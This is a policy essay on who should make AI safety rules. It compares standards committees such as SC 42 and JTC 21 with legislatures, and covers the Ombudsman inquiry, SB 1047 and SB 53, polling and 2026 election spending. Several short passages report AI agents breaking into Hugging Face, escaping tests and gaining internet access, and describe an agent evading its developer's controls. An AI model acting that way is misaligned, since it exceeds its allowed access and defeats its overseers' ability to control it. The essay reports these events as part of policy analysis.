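A standards body could resolve some of the problems with measuring perplexity. A model's perplexity depends on the test passage and on how the model divides text into tokens, because smaller tokens are usually easier to predict. A committee could choose the passages, keep them secret from developers and specify a common unit, such as loss per character. This would be an ordinary measurement standard, and it would make some kinds of gaming harder.

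A committee could not settle by consensus whether perplexity tracks danger, because that is a scientific question and experts disagree on the answer. Past trends are also a poor guide to where to set limits on perplexity. METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated from OpenAI's records that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If a committee had spaced its limits according to the earlier trend, OpenAI's models would have passed them far sooner than it expected.

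### What SC 42 and NIST are working on

SC 42's recent work mostly concerns how to test AI, and leaves the choice of limits to others. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks, takes part in the committee and describes several projects:

- **ISO/IEC 42119-2** covers testing techniques throughout the life of an AI system.
- **ISO/IEC 42119-3** covers methods for checking that a system meets its requirements, including formal proofs and simulation.
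- **ISO/IEC 42119-8**, still in development, covers how to design a good benchmark and how to assess generative AI, including by having testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.
- **ISO/IEC 42003**, also in development, gives guidance on putting ISO/IEC 42001 into practice.

The first two have reached the publication stage and cite MLCommons' benchmarks as examples. This is close to the arrangement Roberts and Ziosi recommend, in which a standard describes sound testing and an outside group maintains the tests. The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, because MLCommons is helping to write a standard on what makes a benchmark good while producing its own benchmarks. The committee therefore needs members who will question MLCommons' advice.

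The standard on benchmarks could help with disputes like the one over perplexity. It could require a test's designer to explain what the test measures, how a developer might cheat on it and when it stops being useful. A regulator could then reject a poor measure more easily, though it would still have to find a better one.

NIST can move faster because it does not need a consensus of national bodies to publish guidance. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on using benchmarks to evaluate language models. The following month its Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks using software and the internet. The initiative covers security, how agents prove their identity, and how agents from different companies work together. NIST has also tried to shorten the formal process by collecting comments from a wider public on early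 drafts and passing the results to standards committees.

Identity is a promising subject for an agent standard because companies have a commercial reason to agree on it. A bank will not let an agent move money without knowing whose agent it is. The standard could also help with safety. If OpenAI's agents had carried a recognised identity when they broke into Hugging Face, the platform might have traced them to OpenAI sooner. But an agent that evades its developer's controls may also discard its identity or use someone else's, which the standard would do little to prevent.

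## How legitimate standards bodies and legislatures are as makers of safety rules

People may reject a timely, effective safety rule if they think the wrong people wrote it. A rule may lack any of Scharpf and Schmidt's three kinds of legitimacy. The people affected may have had no say (input), the procedure may have been closed or unfair (process), or the rule may not solve the problem (output). Critics of standards bodies mostly make the first two complaints, while defenders point to the experts' knowledge and the quality of the results.

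JTC 21 is the best committee to examine because its standards go beyond product safety. Earlier harmonised standards covered matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) cites the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who found that the AI Act is the first law to use such standards to show respect for fundamental rights. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, a longtime participant in European standards work, asked how anyone can "technically translate human rights into standards".

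### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates business lobbying in Brussels, searched online, mainly on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they were involved.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
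| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the committee. Nearly a quarter worked for American companies, including four each at Microsoft and IBM. The four from Chinese companies all worked for Huawei.

The committee's own figures look very different. Its task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC leads, launched a questionnaire on 14 March 2025. The European Commission says the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

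Much of the contradiction may come from the consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with business because they often work for companies, but a self-employed consultant answering a questionnaire might well choose "independent". If it had not counted the 24 consultants as business, business's share of the 143 people would have fallen to 38%, which would have supported the committee's conclusion.

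The samples also differ. An online search finds people who advertise their committee work, and a consultant has more reason to do that than a civil servant. European Commission officials said in their *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, so the search missed at least a quarter of them. People chose whether to answer the questionnaire, and those who care about inclusiveness may have been keener to do so. The Commission did not give the response rate, and the full results are on an internal platform that the public can't use.

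The Commission's account also changed. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry was still the majority. In February 2026 it cited the questionnaire but repeated that it had no official statistics. The platform records only which national body appointed each expert, so even officials with access cannot look up who employs them. On the available evidence, direct employees of companies are probably a large minority, and whether business has a majority depends on how one counts the consultants.

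### How much the numbers matter

Head counts are a poor measure of influence because a company with branches in several EU countries can join the national standards body in each and place its employees in several delegations. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who raised their hands and voiced similar opinions: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described employees of one company who sat in different national delegations and defended each other's comments.

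Companies also have an advantage at the start of drafting. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, another long-time participant, said that a working group often begins with a blank page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and set the terms of the discussion. The company then has less to change if the final standard stays close to that policy.

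These accounts come from a few interviews by a group that campaigns against corporate power, and some interviewees were anonymous. There is also evidence on the other side. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. The consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group, but the environmental coalition ECOS seems mostly to monitor the work.

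The imbalance may begin in the national committees, which decide how each country votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that corporate interests accounted for 56% of the experts it identified on the French AI committee, 50% on the British and 58% on the Dutch (Euronews, 2025). Universities could help reduce this imbalance. In *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, White and Larsson (2025) argued that academics should participate much more, and noted that any Lund University employee could join the work because the university's AI network had supported membership of the Swedish committee.

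The EU also funds the consumer, environmental, union and small-business organisations, but the grants total about €4.2 million a year and have to cover standards of every kind, from machinery to toys. The Commission's evaluation of the system found that these organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the work, and that patchy participation at national level weakens them at European level. The grants pay for experts who can argue in meetings, but the national bodies vote on the drafts.

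### What the public can see

CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents from outsiders and also restrict what participants may say about one another. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal who else was in a meeting, or whom they work for, without consent. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients publicly. Someone at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules were so broad that "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee."

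JTC 21 has been more open than most committees. It has a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. In autumn 2024 its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published an overview of several dozen projects, which he called "highly unusual". But none of this lets an outsider follow an argument over a draft. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) states that all current projects are confidential and refers readers with questions to their national standards body.

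The Commission said the minutes and membership lists were kept from the public to protect personal data and copyright. Free drafts could reduce sales of the finished standards. But neither reason explains why CEN and CENELEC could not publish the number of experts each company employs, since this would reveal no names and none of the text.

### The two court rulings

Whether the public has a right to see more depends largely on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

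The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), began with cracks in a Dublin youth centre. The builder blamed the stone beneath the floors and sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt. A harmonised standard covered that kind of stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret a document written by a private body. The EU court ruled that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it in the *Official Journal*. The judges relied partly on the Commission's control over the system, which includes "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

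In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the court overturned the Commission's refusal to give two non-profits free copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court held that the standards were part of EU law, so people had to be able to find out what they required, and that this public interest outweighed the commercial one.

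The judgment weakened the paywall without removing it. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. It cited EN 18286, the quality management standard, in October 2026, so anyone should be able to request that text. The judgment did not address drafts or minutes, which someone would need to influence a standard or find out who had shaped it.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

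Corporate Europe Observatory tried to extend the argument to the drafting stage. On 12 May 2025 it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. On 16 July, still without an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to:

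- publish the affiliations of the experts;
- make consultants declare their clients;
- publish minutes and working documents;
- improve the balance of interests on the committee.

In August the Commission replied that it did not hold the requested documents. The campaign group could have asked for a review of that answer but did not.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Commission had said it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how the bodies produced them. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the two judgments and sent the Commission 13 questions.

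The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that its earlier statement had been quoted incompletely, and accepted that it had to monitor the work and check the results. CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months, including on how they have helped smaller firms and social groups to participate. But the Commission rejected the demand for documents. It argued that the public interest the court recognised in 2024 does not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas, because a draft is not yet part of EU law. Without such an interest, it said, EU law requires it to refuse access, because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

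The argument is weak where it draws a conclusion about the public interest from a text's status as a draft. The court held that a text's legal force creates an interest in seeing it, but that holding does not rule out other reasons for disclosure. A draft that may soon affect people's rights could justify access because there is still time to change it.

The Commission also refused to apply the rules that govern its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude every company that sells AI systems and deprive the committee of much of its expertise. That is a good argument against banning people with conflicts of interest but a much weaker one against requiring disclosure, since a Microsoft employee could publicly disclose her employer and keep her seat.

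On 30 April 2026 Anjinho sent a second letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She thanked the Commission for clarifying its role but said that important questions about transparency remained. She pointed out that the court had taken no position on minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June on whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

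Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she was satisfied that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She also suggested several ways the Commission could use its existing means to encourage openness. Her office announced the result on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

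Anjinho's decision gives the Commission an independent finding that its oversight was adequate, and it gives the campaigners official support for more openness. It doesn't settle whether the committee is balanced, because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her remit and she was judging only the Commission. Her suggestions aren't binding, though EU institutions followed 78% of such suggestions in the figures she presented in spring 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026).

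Changing the law would be a more lasting remedy, and the Parliament and the Council could do so through the Commission's October 2026 proposal on standardisation. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the consumer organisation BEUC asked for product safety laws detailed enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation. It also wanted the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board to check that new proposals did not hand lawmaking to those bodies. The committee would then have fewer political choices to make, so its membership would matter less.

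### National votes and who can use them

Countries have equal votes at ISO, so a state with half a million people has as much voting power as China or India, and the EU's member states together have far more votes than the United States. Equal voting gives poorer countries a formal say that they lack in making the laws of California or the EU.

A country that only observes a committee has a weaker vote, which can help to block a draft but does not count towards the majority needed to pass one. Full participation in SC 42, which has dozens of standards in preparation, requires staff with the time and knowledge to read them.

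Since employers bear most of the cost of taking part, a country without large AI companies has few people to send. Its national body can still vote, but it may be voting on a text that other countries' experts have already drafted and settled. This helps to explain why the people Roberts and Ziosi interviewed praised the standards bodies' broad international representation but also named participation as one of their main problems.

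American influence comes largely through companies, which do not have to work through the American delegation. Microsoft can join European national bodies through its local branches. Hallensleben said global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones, and that many participants prefer descriptions of good practice to enforceable requirements. One expert on JTC 21 recalled meetings with no other European in the room. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the EU reportedly left ETSI, its telecommunications standards body, out of the AI work because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

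China has sought a leading role in SC 42, but its presence on JTC 21 appears small. This does not prove that either country has obtained the standards it wanted. Confidentiality makes that hard to investigate, because outsiders usually cannot compare a company's first proposal with the final text.

### Who prevails in international committees

The best-known research on this question is *The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli. They surveyed American and European companies about international product and financial reporting standards. They treated standard-setting as a political contest because, even when everyone gains from a common standard, companies that use other methods have to pay to switch.

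Büthe and Mattli found that money and technical skill helped companies get the standards they wanted, but were not enough. A company also needed early information about the international body's plans, and a national system that could present its views effectively. Companies did best when their country's way of making standards fitted the international body's.

Europeans had an advantage in ISO and IEC because a typical European country has one central standards body, which passes news from the international committees to companies and takes a single national position back to the committees. In the United States, hundreds of private organisations compete to write standards, and ANSI has limited control over them. American companies were therefore more likely to hear about a proposal late, when it was harder to change. In financial reporting, the United States had the advantage because it had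 one strong national body, while Europe's system was fragmented.

These findings are evidence against the idea that standards committees simply choose the best technical solution. They also suggest that a formal vote does little to help countries that get involved late, though the surveys did not test this for poorer countries.

The book's predictions may not fully apply to AI. An American company that joins several European delegations gets their early information as well as having its own resources. China has a centralised national system, which on this theory should fit ISO well. The surveys also predate today's AI industry, in which a handful of American companies know far more about frontier models than any national standards body does. Researchers would need to repeat the survey in SC 42 to learn which of these effects is strongest.

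### The defence of standards bodies

Consensus rules give minorities some protection that is not visible from the number of members on each side. If a standards committee decided by simple majority, a business share of 55% would be decisive. Under consensus rules, a consumer group with a serious technical objection can at least hold up a text. But companies can use the same rules to resist a demanding requirement until the others accept a weaker one, and a committee under a deadline has a strong reason to give way.

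Public enquiry is a better safeguard than its critics sometimes admit. Anyone can comment through a national body, and the quality management draft failed at this stage. A committee that industry fully controlled would probably have got the draft through more easily. But the enquiry comes after the experts have settled the standard's structure and many of its compromises.

The Commission's main defence is that the work needs industry's expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is convincing for a method of measuring error rates, but less so for deciding how many errors a job applicant should have to tolerate. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that standards bodies had a strong reputation among governments and industry, groups that don't include the job applicant.

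The most persuasive defence of standards bodies' legitimacy applies only to truly voluntary standards. A company that dislikes ISO/IEC 42001 can ignore it, so the committee that wrote it needs less public approval than a legislature does. The argument weakens once a standard brings a presumption of conformity, as EN 18286 does.

Hallensleben himself acknowledged that standards bodies tend to specify a process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Shrishak gave the example of a company that takes every required step to detect and correct bias in its data and still sells a system that discriminates. An open and balanced committee could write a standard that allows this just as easily as a closed one could.

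### Legislatures on the same tests

Legislatures have the best claim to input legitimacy, but the companies that sit on standards committees also lobby legislators. In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory accused American technology companies of using direct pressure, covert groups and experts they had funded to weaken the draft AI Act. It thinks they succeeded in reducing safety obligations. Moving a decision from a committee to a parliament therefore does not remove corporate influence, and the companies have far more money for lobbying than their critics do.

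Lobbying is easier to see in a legislature than in a standards body. The EU keeps a public register in which lobbying consultancies name their clients, while consultants on JTC 21 need not name theirs. Members of the European Parliament publish their amendments and cast recorded votes on many important texts. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission do their final bargaining in private, but the EU's General Court ruled in *De Capitani* (2018) that the Parliament could not treat the working documents as secret by default. The public therefore has a stronger claim to see a law being made than to see a draft standard, although companies may rely on the standard every day.

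**Hurried procedure.** A legislature can also break its own rules. On 27 November 2025, European Ombudsman Anjinho found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three legislative proposals, on migrant smuggling, farm policy and companies' responsibility for their supply chains. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman points to procedural shortcomings in Commission’s drafting*, the Commission had treated the proposals as urgent and skipped some of its rules on impact assessments and public consultation. Pacheco (2025) reports that the Commission had reopened existing laws in response to outside lobbying.

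Anjinho therefore criticised the preparation of these laws more severely than the oversight of AI standards. The comparison is imperfect because she examined only the Commission's conduct in both cases, not that of the Parliament, the Council or JTC 21. But it gives reason to doubt that a public procedure is always the more careful one. The Commission presented its November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act as part of a similar effort to make EU rules simpler and faster. Anjinho's finding did not cover that proposal, but her 2026 warning that "speed cannot come at the expense of legitimacy" applies to any law that politicians want to pass quickly.

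Legislators also depend on outside advice about frontier models, and at the Senate's AI hearings much of it came from the industry, as it does on standards committees. But legislators have no stake in the product, and they have to defend what they do with the advice at an election. Voters rarely choose a candidate because of one technical rule, so elections are a fairly weak check on the details.

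AI safety rules can affect foreigners who have no vote on who makes them. A model trained in California may give medical advice in Nairobi, where nobody can vote for the legislators who wrote SB 53. If the EU's AI Office restricts the same model, its decision could affect the American company's employees and investors, who have no vote in Europe. Powerful governments can make up for this by lobbying. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. A Kenyan official could also send a letter, but could expect it to get much less attention.

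For Kenyans, an ISO committee has a better claim to legitimacy than the California or EU legislature, because Kenya's national standards body can vote on an international standard. That vote represents Kenyans only loosely, since they did not elect the body and may not know it exists, but they have even less say in either legislature.

### Four processes compared

No process does well on all three tests, and how much each test should count depends on the rule. For a shared method of measuring a model's errors, output matters most, so an expert committee is a reasonable choice. For a limit on how much danger the public must accept, input matters more, which favours a legislature despite its lobbyists and haste. The scores here are rough judgements, and JTC 21's output score could improve quickly if it finished the remaining standards.

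| | Input: did those affected have a say? | Process: was it open and fair? | Output: does the result work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO committee** | **Low to medium.** Countries vote as equals, but companies employ many of the experts and poorer countries struggle to send any | **Medium.** Members can appeal, but outsiders see little of the drafting and often pay for the result | **Medium.** Companies widely use its management standards, which say little about how safe a model must be |
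| **JTC 21** | **Medium.** The EU funds groups that industry would not, but nobody can verify the balance of interests | **Medium.** Public enquiry can defeat a draft and the Commission reviews it, but minutes and employers stay secret | **Low so far.** By late October 2026 it had finished one of the requested standards |
| **Elected legislature** | **High at home, very low abroad.** Citizens can vote legislators out, but foreigners cannot | **Medium to high.** Texts and many votes are public, but final bargaining is private and preparation sometimes rushed | **Medium.** Its rules bind, but it often leaves the hardest limits to others |
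| **Code of Practice process** | **Low to medium.** More than 1,400 people took part, but developers had better access and participants had no vote | **Medium.** The chairs published drafts but decided for themselves what to keep | **Medium to high.** It produced demanding safety commitments in under a year, but companies can refuse to sign |

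## What public debate has done to safety policy so far

Evidence can settle part of the dispute over whether safety experts achieve more by working quietly or by arguing in public. Political scientists have studied a similar question in other fields, and by late 2026 there was some evidence from AI policy too.

### Culpepper's theory of quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers. Managers mostly got the rules they wanted, because few voters were interested, politicians deferred to the managers' expertise, and private committees did much of the drafting. Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue.

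Mark Smith found a similar pattern in American lobbying. Across well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce had taken a position, it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, according to American Affairs. In a later article, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper wrote that business had changed but that quiet politics still seemed "alive and well".

Standards committees work on technical subjects, have private membership and get little press coverage, which are the conditions the theory associates with business influence. Companies should therefore have more influence over a standard than over a statute on the same subject. A safety researcher who joins a committee to avoid publicity also gives up the public attention that tends to weaken that influence. The membership of JTC 21 fits this prediction, but the committee's confidentiality makes it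 difficult to test properly.

The theory predicts who will get their way, not whether the rules will be good. It also works best when businesses agree, but AI companies disagree about regulation. California offers a rough test because State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a frontier AI bill in 2024 amid enormous publicity and another in 2025 with much less.

### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. In the June 2024 version, fines could have reached 10% of the cost of developing the model,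 or 30% for later violations. Nate Soares's description of the bill as little more than annual safety reports therefore understates what it would have required.

Soares also thought the bill's supporters had hidden the real danger. Some may have avoided the subject, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee began its analysis of the bill with an open letter from AI company employees that warned of "human extinction", and repeated the phrase in its own assessment.

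The dispute crossed party lines. Supporters included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and a large trade union. Opponents included OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and the Democratic former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* describes "ferocious pushback" involving 165 companies and organisations.

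Wiener made concessions in August. He dropped a proposed state regulatory division and the threat of perjury charges, and changed the developers' duty from giving "reasonable assurance" of safety to taking "reasonable care". The Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. It passed the weaker version by 30 to 9, which suggests that the growing controversy lost the bill some support.

### How the wording changed the polls

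Both sides commissioned polls on SB 1047. The *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, found 59% support and 20% opposition. But Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reported that 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it, based on an August survey of 1,005 likely voters by the polling firm Bold Decision.

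A Bold Decision poll told respondents that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California, then that SB 1047 could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. Only developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train could face fines that large, and few small startups could afford to train one. The American Prospect, which attributes the poll to the Chamber of Commerce, reports that Wiener called its wording the most manipulative "push poll question" he had ever seen.

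AIPI then wrote a question with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and put it to 1,018 likely voters in September. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. This is the best evidence of public opinion on the bill because people on both sides agreed on the wording. Support was 34 points higher than in Bold Decision's poll, which shows how weakly many voters held their views, although the two surveys also differed in date and in the answers they offered.

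Support in the joint poll also seemed to depend on framing. When the pollsters set out the arguments at greater length, 54% sided with the supporters. When they named prominent people and groups on each side, the figure fell to 48%. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed from 15 points to three, possibly because some well-known names were on unexpected sides, with Musk on one and Pelosi on the other.

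Randomised experiments give better evidence on framing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people across three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more. But the experiments measured only reactions to headlines. Legislatures have limited room on their agendas, so catastrophic risks could still displace immediate harms there.

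### The veto and the law that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost instead of their risks, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

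A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which selects models by the same computing-power threshold. His main stated objection therefore can't have been decisive, unless he thought a threshold acceptable for a transparency law but not for one that restricted releases. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says he gave in to industry pressure, which is plausible but hard to prove from outside.

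The first bill led to the second. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group that included Fei-Fei Li, and SB 53 was written to implement the group's report. According to Transformer, the group mostly endorsed the policies Newsom had vetoed but left out any serious discussion of legal liability. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the compulsory shutdown capability among the provisions left out of SB 53.

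The companies fought SB 53 more quietly, taking their complaints mostly to Wiener's office instead of the newspapers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded the changes made to meet opposition. Besides losing its audits, the bill lost whistleblower protection for contractors, its highest fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and assessments of internal risks became confidential. Culpepper's theory would predict this. But supporters of the insider approach can also cite the episode as evidence, because SB 53 became law and the bill the companies had fought in public did not. The public fight seems to have put frontier safety on the governor's agenda, while private bargaining weakened the resulting law.

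### Opinion by party

Support for regulation remains broad among voters of both parties. The 2024 polls in the table are from California, and the 2026 polls are national.

| Poll | Position | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2024 | Support SB 1047 | 59% | 71% | 51% | 44% |
| AIPI, August 2024 | Support SB 1047 | 65% | 72% | 62% | 57% |
| AIPI with Ball, September 2024 | Support SB 1047 | 62% | 68% | 58% | 53% |
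| Likely voters, September 2026 | Put safety ahead of innovation | 76% | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Want more AI regulation | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |

The September 2026 figures come from *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 people, and the October figures from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two surveys' questions differ too much to show a trend in the party gap, but the gap has not obviously grown. Navigator Research found that overall support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025.

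When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, Republican leaders supported it, but Republican voters opposed it by 50% to 31%, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, a survey of 1,022 voters.

Voters show some signs of division over AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September 2026 that voters trusted Democrats more on the issue. In a Politico poll that month, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents disagreed about whether to slow down if doing so might let other countries take the lead. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports that Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. A campaign for safety tests may therefore keep support from both parties more easily than a campaign for a pause.

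Voters can support AI regulation without choosing a candidate because of it. Navigator Research found that more people wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but that it still ranked behind inflation and the economy. Extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites. Navigator Research also found that voters most trusted independent experts outside both government and the AI industry to write the rules, which favours expert bodies but not committees full of company employees.

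### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a non-profit linked to Public First and specified that the non-profit could not spend it on elections, according to WYSU (2026).

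AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future, which represents the industry side, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, while the safety network Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The industry helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

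After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and campaign finance observers told him that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other general election candidate. AI money supporting Graham totalled between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, but she lost to her Democratic opponent, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

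The safety side had mixed results too. Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat. It had also spent $960,000 supporting a Republican in an Alabama primary who later lost the general election (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race in June after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill (Axios, 2026, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*).

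These results are good evidence that industry spending could not secure a friendly Congress when the public distrusted AI, but poor evidence that voters chose candidates for their views on AI safety. Democrats did well that year for many reasons, and most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost. The clearest votes on AI were about data centres, which Stan reports voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A local vote about a data centre may express worry about electricity prices, noise or jobs, and it does little to make a frontier model safer.

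### The surge of attention in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken".

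President Trump's language changed during the same weeks. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

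Trump's tone changed more than his policy, and Coxon's resignation is only one possible reason for the change in tone. AI agents had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, and on 20 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because one had gained limited internet access. An election was also approaching. In the mid-September survey, only 19% of likely voters approved of Trump's handling of AI and 52% disapproved. Among Republicans, 40% approved but 42% were unsure, so he could lose supporters over the issue.

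In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and planned to seek this agreement through the G20. He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. The surge in public debate may have encouraged his speech, but it had not yet produced a law.

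Other government actions from these months clearly had earlier causes. The EU's AI Office had sent its first formal requests to developers before Coxon resigned. Newsom signed two bills on independent audits of AI, including a revived SB 813, on 9 September, but the legislature had finished its session in August. Attributing everything governments did that autumn to public alarm would exaggerate its effect.

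By October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Neither figure shows how much Coxon changed public opinion, because most Americans already wanted more regulation in 2025.

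### Three earlier technologies

**Recombinant DNA.** In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and colleagues publicly asked other scientists to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held heated public hearings on a planned Harvard laboratory and suspended the riskier work. It then appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. After hearing evidence for months, the board recommended allowing the research with a few more safeguards than the federal guidelines required.

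Cambridge is good evidence that public involvement need not produce crude rules. The scientists had also warned of a danger nobody had yet seen, as some AI researchers do. But most of the scientists worked in universities and depended on federal grants, so the government could enforce the guidelines by threatening to withdraw money. Frontier AI companies don't need those grants. The Cambridge residents also had months to study one type of laboratory, which is very different from voting on AI in a national election.

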